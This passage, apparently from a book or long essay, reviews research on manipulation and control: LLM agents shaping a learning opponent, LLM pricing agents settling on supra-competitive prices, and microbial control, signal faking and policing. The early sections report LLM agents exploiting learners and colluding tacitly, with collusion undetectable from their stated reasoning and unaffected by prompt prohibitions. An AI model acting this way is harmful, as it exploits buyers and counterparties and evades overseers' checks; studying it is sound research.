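The optimisers in these proofs already know much about the game and the learner. Machine-learning researchers have tried to train agents that discover for themselves how to influence a learner, an approach called "opponent shaping". An early method, LOLA, built the opponent's learning rule into the agent's updates, so the agent had to know that rule. Later methods let the agent play a series of games before updating. By then, the opponent has changed its strategy several times, and the agent can learn which of its moves led to changes that benefited it.

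Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small model. An ordinary learner updated its strategy after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five games, to maximise its total payoff from all of them. For comparison, the researchers also had two ordinary learners play each other. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, they used Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the moves match and the other if they differ, and the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone.

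| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.00 → 4.06 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 4.00 → 3.99 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 → 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 2.60 → 7.92 |

Shaping raised the total payoff in two of the four games and left it essentially unchanged in the other two. The learner was worse off in three of the four. The comparison makes shaping look better than it should in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two ordinary learners end up defecting against each other. Mutual cooperation would have produced a total of about 6.

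The learner's payoff of 0.10 is surprisingly low, since even an extortionate zero-determinant strategy can't hold a sensible opponent below 1. The shaper pushed the payoff this low by influencing what the learner learned. It started by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation to almost nothing. A no-regret algorithm would have protected the learner, because over a long game it would have earned about as much as constant defection.

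The same technique can help both players if the shaper has a different goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in cooperation, and the learner averaged 2.86. All these results come from one small model choosing between two moves, so they show that shaping is possible but not how well it would work on stronger systems.

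### Language models that set prices

Language models can also reach high prices without any special training. Fish and colleagues let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The agents couldn't communicate, but they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. Instructions that repeated the goal of long-run profit led to profits close to a monopolist's, while instructions that mentioned selling more at a lower price led to somewhat lower prices. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

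The prospect of retaliation seems to be part of the reason. Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in some of the games and replaced an agent's notes with notes that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices themselves for several periods.

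A regulator probably could not reliably catch collusion just by reading the agents' reasoning, or prevent it just by forbidding it in their instructions. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that, across nine language models, how collusively a model priced did not track how faithfully it described its reasoning. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of models that competed by choosing quantities, and found that forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

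The information a pricing agent receives can matter more than the model it uses. Bichler and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one arrangement, each agent set a price every period after seeing the full price history, including its rival's prices. In another, an agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 periods it set new probabilities for drawing its prices.

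| Sellers | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Two agents with full price histories | 15% |
| Two agents with summaries | 95% |
| One agent with summaries and one standard learning algorithm | 72–84% |

Demand was fixed in this market, so the differences are pure transfers. In a second market, where demand fell as prices rose, agents with full histories reduced the total surplus by 12.9% compared with the Nash equilibrium, while agents with summaries reduced it by 0.8%.

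In the last row of the table, the language model took 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods by undercutting algorithms that were still exploring. A firm could therefore profit from adopting such an agent even though the agent's prices were fairly low.

An agent with full histories could also steer a simple rival toward higher prices. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired such an agent with a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third period on, the agent matched the rule's price. Each tie counted as a sale for the rule, so it kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum price in period 21.

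Better-informed algorithms were harder to beat. One algorithm used the agent's prices to calculate what every price it could have charged would have earned. It then stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit.

### The seller that raises the price

Real sellers will often use different models. Lee put four sellers in a market where demand responds to price and ran 20 games of 200 periods for each of 11 combinations of models. The models were the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. The table shows average results over the last 50 periods, in the market's own money units.

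| Sellers | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.020 | 0.326 | 1.346 |
| Joint monopoly | 0.360 | 0.804 | 1.164 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.861 | 0.439 | 1.300 |
| Four Claude | 0.499 | 0.706 | 1.205 |
| Four Gemini | 0.235 | 0.673 | 0.908 |
| Four GPT | 0.290 | 0.255 | 0.545 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.573 | 0.674 | 1.247 |
| One of each | 0.978 | 0.335 | 1.313 |

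Every combination in the table produced a lower total than the Nash equilibrium, and two produced a lower total than a monopoly would. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, the sellers got stuck at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. The GPT sellers mostly drifted above the monopoly price too, because each kept its price close to its rivals' prices and none determined whether that price was profitable. Buyers lost heavily, even though no seller controlled the market. On average, the sellers also earned less than under competition, though their loss could be due to chance.

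Gemini had the clearest influence over other models. It always opened with the highest price, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini cut buyers' surplus by a third and raised the sellers' combined profit by about half, while reducing the sum of the two by 4%.

Most of the sellers' gain went to DeepSeek. In the mixed market, the DeepSeek sellers followed the Gemini sellers but charged less, averaging 1.79 compared with Gemini's 1.85. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the possible gain from moving from competitive to monopoly profit, and the Gemini sellers captured 59%. When all four sellers were DeepSeek, they captured 24%. The Gemini sellers could have cut their own prices in response, but across all the markets, Gemini did so after only 22% of new undercuts once the first 30 periods were over.

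## What happens when one microbe sets its partner's production?

In the microbial model of Kallus and colleagues, one type of cell sets what another type produces, whereas a pricing algorithm can only influence what its rivals charge. This control eventually leads to slower growth, which they call the "curse of control".

### Trade between leaky cells

In the model, two types of cell live together, and both need two metabolites, A and B. Metabolites are small molecules that cells make and use, such as amino acids. Every cell can make both A and B, but the molecules leak into neighbouring cells, so a cell can live partly on what others produce.

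A cell's growth rate is the amount of A inside it multiplied by the amount of B inside it, so a cell with plenty of one and little of the other grows slowly. Growth uses up equal amounts of both. For a cell of type 1, the amount of A changes at the rate

production of A + 3n₂(A₂ − A₁) − 0.05A₁ − A₁B₁.

A₁ and B₁ are the amounts of A and B inside a type 1 cell, A₂ is the amount of A inside a type 2 cell, and n₂ is type 2's share of the population. The second term is the leakage between the two types. A flows from cells with more of it to cells with less, and the 3 determines how fast. The third term is A that decays or drifts away, and the last is A used for growth. B₁, A₂ and B₂ have similar equations.

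Each cell has a fixed production budget, which it can spend on metabolite A, metabolite B, or a mix of the two. In the main example of control, a type 1 cell that spends its whole budget on one metabolite can make 1 unit of A or 1 unit of B per unit of time, while a type 2 cell can make 0.67 units of A or 1.49 units of B.

If one type grows faster, its share of the population rises, which changes how much of each metabolite is available. The shares keep shifting until both types grow at the same rate or one has nearly disappeared. When the types coexist in equilibrium, anything that lowers their shared growth rate therefore harms both.

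The benefit of trade is easiest to see if we ignore the small losses from decay. A cell living only among its own kind has to make A and B in equal amounts. Type 1 splits its budget evenly and grows at a rate of 0.50. Type 2 has to spend more than two-thirds of its budget on A, which it makes inefficiently, and grows at 0.46. If 60 cells of type 1 make only A and 40 cells of type 2 make only B, together they produce 60 units of A and about 60 of B, enough for all 100 cells to grow at 0.60.

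### What the cells do without control

Without control, each cell adjusts its production to maximise its own growth, given what leaks in from outside, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Kallus and colleagues found that the population reaches the same equilibrium even when production adjusts slowly, for instance through rare mutations, because a mutant with a better production mix can always spread.

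Self-interested cells specialise mostly, but not completely. With losses included, the equations give an equilibrium in which 62% of cells are type 1 and each type devotes about 84% of its budget to the metabolite it is relatively good at. Both types grow at 0.53, compared with 0.47 for type 1 alone, 0.43 for type 2 alone and 0.56 under complete specialisation.

The cells don't specialise completely because metabolites leak slowly between them. A type 1 cell that made only A would contain less B than A, and could grow faster by making a little B itself, even though type 2 makes B more efficiently. Making this B helps the cell itself but slightly lowers growth for everyone. When metabolites move between cells faster, complete specialisation becomes an equilibrium for a wider range of efficiencies.

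### The curse, step by step

In this version of the model, type 1 can set both types' production. Kallus and colleagues cite the 1994 folk theorem as a parallel, but a type 1 cell controls its partner's production directly and doesn't need threats.

The model sets all production to the levels that make type 1 grow fastest at the current population mix, regardless of the effect on type 2. It recalculates these levels as type 1's share rises. The table gives solutions of the equations, starting from equal numbers of the two types.

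| Type 1's share | Type 1's growth | Type 2's growth | Average growth | Part of type 1's budget spent on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 65% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 79% |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 56% |
| 97% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 51% |

Type 2 makes only B throughout. It gets A only from leaks out of type 1 cells, so type 1 can limit type 2's growth by keeping A scarce. Type 2 then can't use much of the B it makes, so the B builds up and leaks into type 1 cells, which need it.

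When the two types are equally common, controlling its partner's production lets type 1 grow at 0.79 instead of 0.54. But type 1 soon outnumbers the partner that supplies its B. As type 2's share falls, type 1 has to make more B itself and gains less from trade. The shares settle when type 1 makes up about 97% of the population. It then splits its budget almost evenly, as it would if it lived alone, and grows only about 1% faster than it would alone.

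| | Type 1's share in equilibrium | Growth rate of both types |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 62% | 0.53 |
| Type 1 in control | 97% | 0.47 |
| Complete specialisation | 59% | 0.56 |

Kallus and colleagues found that control by type 2 also leads to slower growth than no control. Control therefore lowers the growth of the controller, the partner and the whole population relative to the uncontrolled equilibrium. This meets the strictest standard for a lower collective payoff, which requires that everyone be worse off.

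The controller gains for a while. Kallus and colleagues started two populations, one with control and one without, each with equal numbers of both types, and counted the type 1 cells in each. The count in the uncontrolled population caught up after 13.5 units of time, when type 1 had multiplied 1,420-fold in both. That growth is about ten and a half doublings, which would take less than half a day if the cells doubled every hour. From then on, the controller has fewer cells than it would have had without control, and the gap keeps growing.

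The population as a whole does worse from the start. When the two types are equal in number, average growth is 0.49 with control and 0.53 without, so type 1's early gain is smaller than type 2's loss. By the time the two populations have the same number of type 1 cells, the controlled one has only about a tenth as many type 2 cells as the uncontrolled one.

### Why doesn't the controller dictate specialisation?

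Type 1 could avoid the loss by dictating what both types would have done anyway. It could do even better by making only A and having its partner make only B. The shares would then settle at 59% and 41%, and both types would grow at 0.56.

At equal numbers, the controller in the model does this. It stops as its share rises, because at each new mix a different split of its budget would make it grow faster immediately. At 59% and 41%, for example, type 1 could move about 13% of its budget from A to B. Its own growth would rise from 0.56 to 0.68, and its partner's would fall from 0.56 to 0.26. But that difference in growth changes the mix, and the new mix is worse for type 1.

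The curse therefore comes from how the controller chooses, not from having too much power. The controller maximises its growth at the current mix and ignores how the mix will change in response. A controller that maximised its growth in the final equilibrium would do at least as well as it would without control.

People who make this mistake can notice it and change their policy, but cells can't plan, and natural selection often favours whatever multiplies fastest now. Selection can still produce restraint if the controller's success depends on its partner's survival. Hafer-Hahmann's tapeworms, for example, would die with their copepod hosts if they made the hosts reckless too early. In the leaky-trade model, the loss from taking too much comes much later, after about ten doublings, and the controller shares it with every other cell of its type.

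### Can a manipulator spread?

Competition between groups could make up for the lack of foresight, because groups with a greedy controller grow more slowly. Kallus and colleagues tested this with a population divided into patches. Each patch starts with two cells, of the same type or different types. The cells multiply for a fixed time, and then the cells from all the patches disperse and start new patches.

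The researchers introduced a mutant of type 2 that could manipulate whichever cell it shared a patch with. The mutant couldn't spread when it was rare. It did better than its partner within a patch, but patches with a manipulator produced fewer cells than patches where ordinary type 1 and type 2 cells traded freely, and the cells from the free-trading patches greatly outnumbered it.

When the mutant started out common enough, it drove both ordinary types extinct, which left it with no partner to manipulate or trade with. A type 2 cell among its own kind grows at only 0.43 in this example, about a fifth more slowly than the two ordinary types did together. Selection between groups can therefore keep a harmful manipulator out, but it can't remove one that has become common.

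In a single well-mixed population, the controlled partner survives at about 3% of the total, so chance could also end the arrangement by wiping that partner out. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of how microbes that feed one another evolve, lists the extinction of a partner with too small a population as one way such relationships collapse.

### Two other curses

Two other paradoxes in the leaky-trade model help to interpret the curse of control. One is that a cell type can become rarer by becoming more efficient. If both types specialise completely and losses are negligible, type 2's share is 1/(1 + b), where b is how much B it can make. As b rises from 2 to 20, type 2's share falls from 33% to 5%, because the population needs fewer B-makers for each A-maker. But the growth rate of both types rises from 0.67 to 0.95.

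In the patch simulations, type 2 mutants with successively higher values of b replaced their ancestors, and each time type 2 ended up as a smaller part of a larger population. A type's share is therefore a poor measure of how well it is doing. Control raises the controller's share from 62% to 97% while slowing its growth, and efficiency can lower a type's share while speeding its growth.

The other paradox is that a cell type can lower everyone's growth by getting better at the task it is bad at. Suppose type 2 can make 1.82 units of B but very little A. It makes only B, which is what the population needs from it. If it becomes somewhat better at making A, each type 2 cell gains by making some A for itself, so it makes less B and the shared growth rate falls. If it becomes much better at making A, growth rises again.

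| Type 2's efficiency at making A | Result in the patch simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Original type |
| 0.57 | Mutant can't spread |
| 0.625 | Mutant spreads, and the total population shrinks |
| 0.71 | Mutant spreads, and the total population grows beyond its original size |

The mutant in the third row spreads because its better A production benefits patches that contain only type 2 cells enough to outweigh the losses in mixed patches. Here selection lowers the total without any cell controlling another.

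Being unable to make A works like a commitment to make only B. It helps because the partner responds to it, just as the other player responds to Row's commitment in Conitzer's small game. *Economic microbiology*, a review of economic models of microbes, describes a similar result from a different model, in which communities can grow faster when individual species can't make essential resources for themselves and have to trade.

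The population grows faster when type 2 can only make B than when a greedy type 1 controls type 2's production, even though type 2 has no choice but to make B in both cases. If type 2 can only make B, type 1 responds to what is available by specialising in A, whereas a type 1 that controls its partner withholds A to slow that partner down.

### How far to trust the model

Kallus and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "mostly a theoretical construct", and the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the work, *Paradoxes in microbial economies* (2017), calls the curse "largely theoretical". No experiment appears to have tested it directly. The detailed results on control come from one set of efficiencies, so they show that the curse can occur but not how common it would be.

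Several assumptions favour the controller. Its power is complete, using that power takes no resources, and its partner can't evolve resistance. The result is more striking because control backfires even under these conditions. Resistance might protect the partnership by limiting what the controller can take, or harm it by using up resources on both sides.

Other assumptions make the curse easier to produce. The partner is useful to the controller only as a supplier, and no third type could replace it. The population also grows at a constant rate indefinitely. In a short association, or one where a limited food supply soon runs out, the controller might never reach the point where control stops benefiting it. Kallus and colleagues say that whether to exploit another microbe or compete with it may depend on how long the association lasts.

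Later models of microbial exchange have mostly left out control. In *Adaptation of metabolite leakiness leads to symbiotic chemical exchange*, each species adjusts how much it leaks and takes up to improve its own growth. Some cells benefit from leaking a metabolite, but the benefit fades as the metabolite builds up outside. A second species that consumes the metabolite preserves the benefit, and both species grow faster.

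*CorleoneGame* (Sager, Plate and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 25 biological games that unfold over time. The largest has ten bacterial strains in five pairs. Each strain secretes a metabolite that its partner needs, while all ten compete for the same carbon. Every strain sets only its own secretion, and the model assumes that it values its partner's growth as well as its own. In the calculated equilibrium, several strains cut their secretion sharply when carbon is scarce, because helping a partner grow then brings little in return. The library doesn't cover leader-follower equilibria, and none of its strains can set another's production.

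### Faking another species' signals

Real microbes can influence what others produce, and the best-studied way is through signals. In quorum sensing, bacteria release a signal molecule and switch on a resource-intensive collective behaviour, such as making a toxin, once the molecule reaches a certain concentration. This keeps them from starting before there are enough of them for it to work. Other species that can add or remove the molecule can also influence when the behaviour starts.

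*Dishonest Signaling in Microbial Conflicts* (Hashem and Van Impe, 2022) describes an experiment by Karina Xavier and Bonnie Bassler in which *Escherichia coli* was grown with either of two *Vibrio* species that respond to a signal called autoinducer-2 (AI-2). *E. coli* first releases AI-2 and later takes it up again. It made the *Vibrio* switch on their AI-2 responses too early while it was releasing the signal, and late or not at all while it was taking the signal up.

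Hashem and Van Impe modelled what a species could gain from this. In their model, one strain makes a toxin, which takes 10% of its metabolic energy, and competes for limited food with a rival strain that is sensitive to the toxin. The first strain wins if it waits for its signal to build up before making toxin, but loses if it starts from the beginning, because it then uses energy on toxin while its own numbers are still small and there are few rivals to kill. The rival can therefore gain by releasing the same signal, which triggers the toxin too soon, even if the rival can't detect the signal itself.

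The manipulation benefits the rival only when signals take little energy to make. Since the bacteria multiply exponentially, they release most of their signal late, and a rival that wants to trigger the toxin much earlier has to spend several times as much energy on signals as the toxin-maker does. The rival can do this easily if the toxin-maker spends 0.001% of its energy on signals. If the toxin-maker spends 0.4% and responds only to a correspondingly high concentration, the rival loses more by faking the signal than it gains.

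The toxin-maker can therefore protect itself by using a signal that takes more energy to make. In well-mixed liquid, putting about 0.3% of its energy into the signal was enough to make faking harmless. In a simulated biofilm, a layer of bacteria growing on a surface, it took about 2%, because much of the signal drifted away. The energy needed for the signal rose with the energy the strain put into its toxin, but didn't depend on how deadly the toxin was.

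This protection slows the toxin-maker's growth even when no rival is faking a signal, so the possibility of control can do harm by itself. Hashem and Van Impe also tested a strain with two signals, only one of which the rival could fake. Faking had no effect if the strain waited for both signals to reach their thresholds, but the strain was still vulnerable if it responded to either one or to their average.

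In this model the manipulator can gain, and the gain doesn't later reverse as it does in the leaky-trade model. The strains compete and supply each other with nothing, so the manipulator loses nothing by weakening its victim. Hashem and Van Impe measured success by each strain's share of the final population, which can't show whether the total population rose or fell. It probably fell, because energy spent on toxins and signals doesn't go into new cells, and a toxin released earlier has longer to kill.

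### Influence, or control?

Experiments confirm that one species' signals can change another's behaviour, but not always to the sender's advantage. In *Interspecies quorum sensing signals modulate multicellular organization and enhance contact-dependent antagonism*, *E. coli* caused clumps of *Vibrio cholerae* to break up. When the *E. coli* gene needed to make the signal AI-2 was removed, *E. coli* no longer changed the activity of key *V. cholerae* genes. The signal also made *V. cholerae* better at attacking cells it touched, which would harm the sender if those cells include *E. coli*.

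Other signals help both species. Laganenka and Sourjik (2018), in *Autoinducer 2-Dependent Escherichia coli Biofilm Formation Is Enhanced in a Dual-Species Coculture*, found that the signal AI-2 from *Enterococcus faecalis* made *E. coli* begin its collective behaviour at lower densities. The two species clumped together and formed mixed biofilms, in which both became more resistant to stress. In Hashem and Van Impe's model, by contrast, triggering a partner early harmed the toxin-maker.

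Such responses don't prove that the sender evolved to manipulate the receiver. AI-2 is a by-product of ordinary metabolism, and many bacteria release it with no known way to detect it. *Detection of AI-2 Receptors in Genomes of Enterobacteriaceae* points out that a molecule counts as a signal between species only if it evolved mainly to cause the response. Otherwise, the receiver may just be reacting to its neighbour's waste.

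Interference with signals can change which microbes succeed in a living host. *E. coli* uses AI-2 to find a niche in the mouse gut. In *Interplay between chemotaxis, quorum sensing, and metabolism regulates Escherichia coli-Salmonella Typhimurium interactions*, researchers added a strain that made too much AI-2. Ordinary *E. coli* could no longer follow the signal and failed to occupy the niche. As a result, it no longer put *Salmonella* that couldn't use the sugar mannose at a disadvantage.

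Some microbes may come closer to setting a partner's production. *Auxotrophic interactions* reviews aquatic microbes that depend on others for a nutrient they need but can't make, and describes two ways they could act as parasites. They could force the partner to spend more energy making the nutrient, or harm it with a toxin so that it releases the molecules they need. The second resembles the greedy controller because it gets more out of the partner now but leaves less of it for later.

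Testing the curse would require comparing the growth of two strains that exchange nutrients, with and without one strain's ability to change the other's production. *Metabolic Exchange and Energetic Coupling between Nutritionally Stressed Bacterial Species* studied two species that meet some of these requirements. They exchange metabolites, and one of them, *Desulfovibrio vulgaris*, makes a molecule that blocks AI-2 activity when lactate and sulfate are available. A test of the curse would also have to run long enough, because in the leaky-trade model, anyone who stopped counting before the tenth doubling would conclude that control is beneficial.

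## When does enforcement among microbes help the group?

Some microbes poison or starve members of their own group, and the group does better as a result. Biologists call this policing, which means suppressing or harming group members that compete selfishly or don't contribute. They call a cell a "cheat" if it benefits from something other cells make but contributes none itself, though the word doesn't imply intention.

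*Sharing the sandbox* (Bruger and Waters, 2015), a review of bacterial cooperation, describes policing by direct harm and by withholding benefits. Direct harm can work without cells recognising cheats if the same genetic switch turns on a cell's contribution to the group, its production of a toxin, and its immunity to that toxin. The toxin can then spread everywhere, because it kills only cells in which the switch is off. Withholding benefits works if a host sends fewer resources to partners that give little back.

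### A toxin that spares contributors

*A toxin-mediated policing system in Bacillus optimizes division of labor* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) studies *Bacillus velezensis*, a bacterium that lives on plant roots. It forms biofilms, in which a matrix of sugars and protein fibres holds the cells together. Only some cells make the matrix, but all benefit from it. The cells are genetically identical but differ in whether a regulatory protein called Spo0A is active.

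Spo0A links the contribution to the toxin and the immunity in three steps:

1. When Spo0A is active, the cell makes matrix.
2. Spo0A also increases the amount of an enzyme that produces the raw material for a group of toxins, the bacillunoic acids.
3. The toxin inside the cell switches on the genes for a pump that removes it, and this makes the cell immune.

A cell with inactive Spo0A has no matrix production, no toxin and no pump, so toxin from its neighbours can kill it.

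Huang and colleagues tested these links by disrupting them. Bacteria without the gene for Spo0A made much less toxin and became sensitive to it. In another strain, they made the enzyme depend on the sugar xylose. Without xylose, the strain lost both its toxicity to other bacteria and its immunity, and adding more xylose gradually restored both.

Huang and colleagues also filmed young biofilms for three hours. All the cells that died were nonproducers, and significantly more of them were touching a producer than not. The team added this evidence after reviewers objected that the original images didn't show that the killing was selective. Many nonproducers survived even next to producers. The researchers think this incomplete killing preserves the benefits of having different cell types, since nonproducers may be useful in other ways.

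Researchers disabled policing in two ways to find out what it does for the group. One mutant couldn't make the toxin, and in the other every cell was permanently immune to it. Both mutants grew about as well as the ordinary strain, but a smaller share of their cells made matrix. Their biofilms started later, reached a lower maximum weight and broke up sooner. The mutants also tolerated antibiotics, salt and other stresses less well, made less of two other shared products, and colonised plant roots less successfully.

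The energy that a cell saves by not making toxin can't explain the results for both mutants, because the permanently immune strain can still make it. The killing itself is the most likely explanation, though it might help the group partly by releasing nutrients from the dead cells, as researchers have suggested for the related species *Bacillus subtilis*.

The dead cells have the same genes as the cells that killed them, so a gene for this system can spread if the whole biofilm grows better, even though some of the cells that carry it die.

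### Does cyanide keep cheats in check?

The cheats in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* differ genetically from the contributors. When the only food is casein, a milk protein, the bacteria have to digest it with enzymes that they secrete in response to quorum-sensing signals. Mutants without a working LasR signal receptor don't secrete these enzymes, but they can eat what other cells have digested.

In laboratory cultures, these cheats usually level off at 20–40% of the population. Researchers proposed in 2015 that the contributors hold them back with hydrogen cyanide, whose production depends on the same signals. In strains that can't make cyanide, the cheats can reach 80–90%, and too few contributors remain to feed the population.

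Contributors need protection from the cyanide they produce. Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase*, traced this protection to an enzyme that lets cells keep using oxygen when cyanide is present. About 470 micromoles of cyanide per litre killed half of the ordinary bacteria, but only 60 killed half of the cheats. When the researchers removed the enzyme from the contributors, cheats rose from 1% to about 50% of the population within three days, and the culture couldn't be kept going past the fifth day.

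Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their 24-hour cultures, cheats did equally well whether or not the contributors could make cyanide. Cheats also tolerated added cyanide as well as ordinary bacteria did, because the cyanide switched on their resistance genes. In well-aerated cultures like those of the 2015 study, the team detected no cyanide. They suggest that cheats level off instead because contributors are more numerous at first and so are more likely to acquire useful mutations.

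These results are hard to reconcile. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary bacteria survived 3.5 times as well as cheats at a concentration of 100 micromoles per litre, while Smith and colleagues found no difference at that concentration. The teams used different growth conditions, which may matter because the resistance genes respond to their surroundings. Smith and colleagues also followed their mixed cultures for at most three days, and populations without cyanide tend to collapse later than that. Longer experiments link the loss of cyanide to collapse, but they give other mutations more time to affect the result.

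Whether policing helps also depends on whether the group contains cheats. Yan and colleagues cite the 2015 finding that, without cheats, bacteria that make cyanide grow more slowly and reach a lower density than those that don't. On that evidence, cyanide slows the growth of a group without cheats but can save one in which cheats have appeared. Smith and colleagues measured no loss of growth from cyanide in cheat-free groups under their conditions.

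### A virus as the enforcer

*Pseudomonas* can also restrain cheats without cyanide. Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) studied a strain that lacks the genes for making cyanide (*Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing constrains social cheats*). They moved five populations to fresh casein every day, and cheats never exceeded 10% in any of them.

The strain carries seven viruses in its DNA, which are mostly dormant, but a few cells release particles that can infect others. One of the viruses, RC3, is much more dangerous to cells without working LasR. When Chen and colleagues grew these mutants alone on food that needed no digestion, the virus built up for about a week and then burst so many cells that only about 20% of the earlier number survived. Ordinary cells with the same virus kept growing normally. How LasR protects them is still unknown.

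The team then put RC3 into a different strain that couldn't make cyanide, and started mixed cultures with 90% contributors and 10% cheats.

| | Cultures | Stopped growing by the fifth transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the virus | 11 | 11 |
| With the virus | 11 | 0 |

In this experiment, policing helped the group. The virus benefits too, because it is copied whenever its host divides and would have no hosts left if cheats ruined the population.

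### Police that cheat

Policing can also evolve in a laboratory within a few months. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into mounds and some of them turn into hardy spores. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, these cheats have repeatedly spread in experiments, and some of the populations then crashed or died out.

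*MyxoEE-5* summarises an experiment that Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer published in 2011. Four populations of a strain with normal spore production went through 20 cycles of growth and starvation. In each cycle, the researchers mixed them with a fresh supply of the same cheat, then killed it with an antibiotic. The cheat therefore couldn't evolve, while the other bacteria could.

The cheat outcompeted the normal strain at the start, but by the end the evolved bacteria outcompeted the cheat. They also protected their ancestor when the researchers mixed all three, and suppressed other cheats they had never encountered. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation* (Khan, 2024), nobody has identified how they do this.

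The evolved bacteria, though, made fewer spores than their ancestor when no cheat was present, and they could cheat on that ancestor. Their policing spread because it helped them compete, and any benefit to others was a side effect. Policing raises the group's output only if cheats would otherwise do more damage than the policing does.

### Policing and obedience inside a cell

A similar conflict occurs within a single bacterial cell among plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves. They often carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance. A few copies can help the cell, but each one uses energy and materials, so the cell grows fastest with an intermediate number. A plasmid that copies itself faster than the others gains a larger share of the copies, even if this slows the cell's growth.

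Many plasmids make an inhibitor that spreads through the cell and slows the copying of all the plasmids in it. In *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013) modelled this with three traits that can mutate: how fast a plasmid copies itself without the inhibitor, how much inhibitor it makes ("policing"), and how strongly the inhibitor binds to it ("obedience").

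A simplified version with invented numbers shows why restraint needs both policing and obedience. Suppose each plasmid makes one unit of inhibitor and copies itself at a rate of 1/(1 + 0.4I), where I is the total inhibitor in the cell.

| Plasmids in the cell | Copying rate of each | New copies per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

Doubling the number of plasmids raises the number of new copies by only 10%, so a cell with too many will return to its usual number over the next few divisions. If the plasmids made no inhibitor, or if the inhibitor didn't bind to them, each would copy itself at a rate of 1 however many there were, and an excess would persist or grow.

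This enforcement is vulnerable to plasmids that make the inhibitor but respond only weakly to it. A mutant with a sensitivity of 0.15 instead of 0.4 copies itself twice as fast as its nine neighbours. It could increase this advantage by making extra inhibitor, slowing its neighbours further.

Selection within a cell favours disobedient plasmids, but selection between cells works against them. As they take over a cell, it fills up with plasmid copies, grows more slowly and leaves fewer descendants than cells with obedient plasmids. The plasmids in the model can't move to another cell, so they can't escape the damage.

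Kentzoglanakis and colleagues started their simulations with plasmids that neither made the inhibitor nor responded to it. Both traits evolved to high levels. Cells divided faster and died less often than in simulations where only the basic copying speed could evolve. The plasmids also benefited, because fewer daughter cells ended up without plasmids and a larger share of the population carried them.

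Without the inhibitor, plasmids that copy themselves even slightly faster than is best for the cell grow in number from one generation to the next until the cell dies. The inhibitor creates a margin of safety above and below the best speed.

Restrained plasmids also took over when mixed with plasmids that ignored the inhibitor, whether the two kinds started in the same cells or in different ones. Selection between cells was strong because plasmids within a cell varied only about a tenth as much as plasmids from different cells.

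When making the inhibitor slowed the host's growth, the plasmids evolved to make less of it. They compensated by evolving a lower baseline copying rate and a slightly stronger response to the inhibitor. These changes still kept copying under control, but less precisely, so cells divided more slowly and lost their plasmids more often.

### Withholding resources from poor partners

Plants may enforce cooperation by cutting supplies. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules on the roots of soybeans and other legumes, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them in return. One plant usually houses several strains, so a strain could save energy by supplying little nitrogen while the others kept the plant healthy. According to Bruger and Waters, the plant gives such strains less oxygen and fewer nutrients.

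Toby Kiers and colleagues tested this in 2003 by surrounding soybean nodules with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria inside, from a normally cooperative strain, had almost nothing to convert. Their reproductive success fell by about half, and measurements suggested that the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. Because the researchers used the same strain throughout, they could rule out the explanation that uncooperative strains just grow badly.

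This treatment stopped nearly all nitrogen supply, so it can't show how well plants detect a strain that gives only slightly less than others. Plants also can't easily target one strain if it shares a nodule with a better one.

It is also unclear whether cutting off supplies counts as punishment. In 2010, Glen Weyl and colleagues argued that the published data on legumes fit a simpler explanation, in which a partner that gives little does badly because it gets little back. A plant might send fewer resources to an unproductive nodule for the same reason it sends fewer to a shaded leaf. If so, the plant gives up nothing to enforce cooperation and may save resources. Bruger and Waters similarly expect sanctions to arise more easily between partners that exchange benefits than among cells that poison one another, because poisoning takes energy and may kill relatives.

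### Who pays for the toxin?

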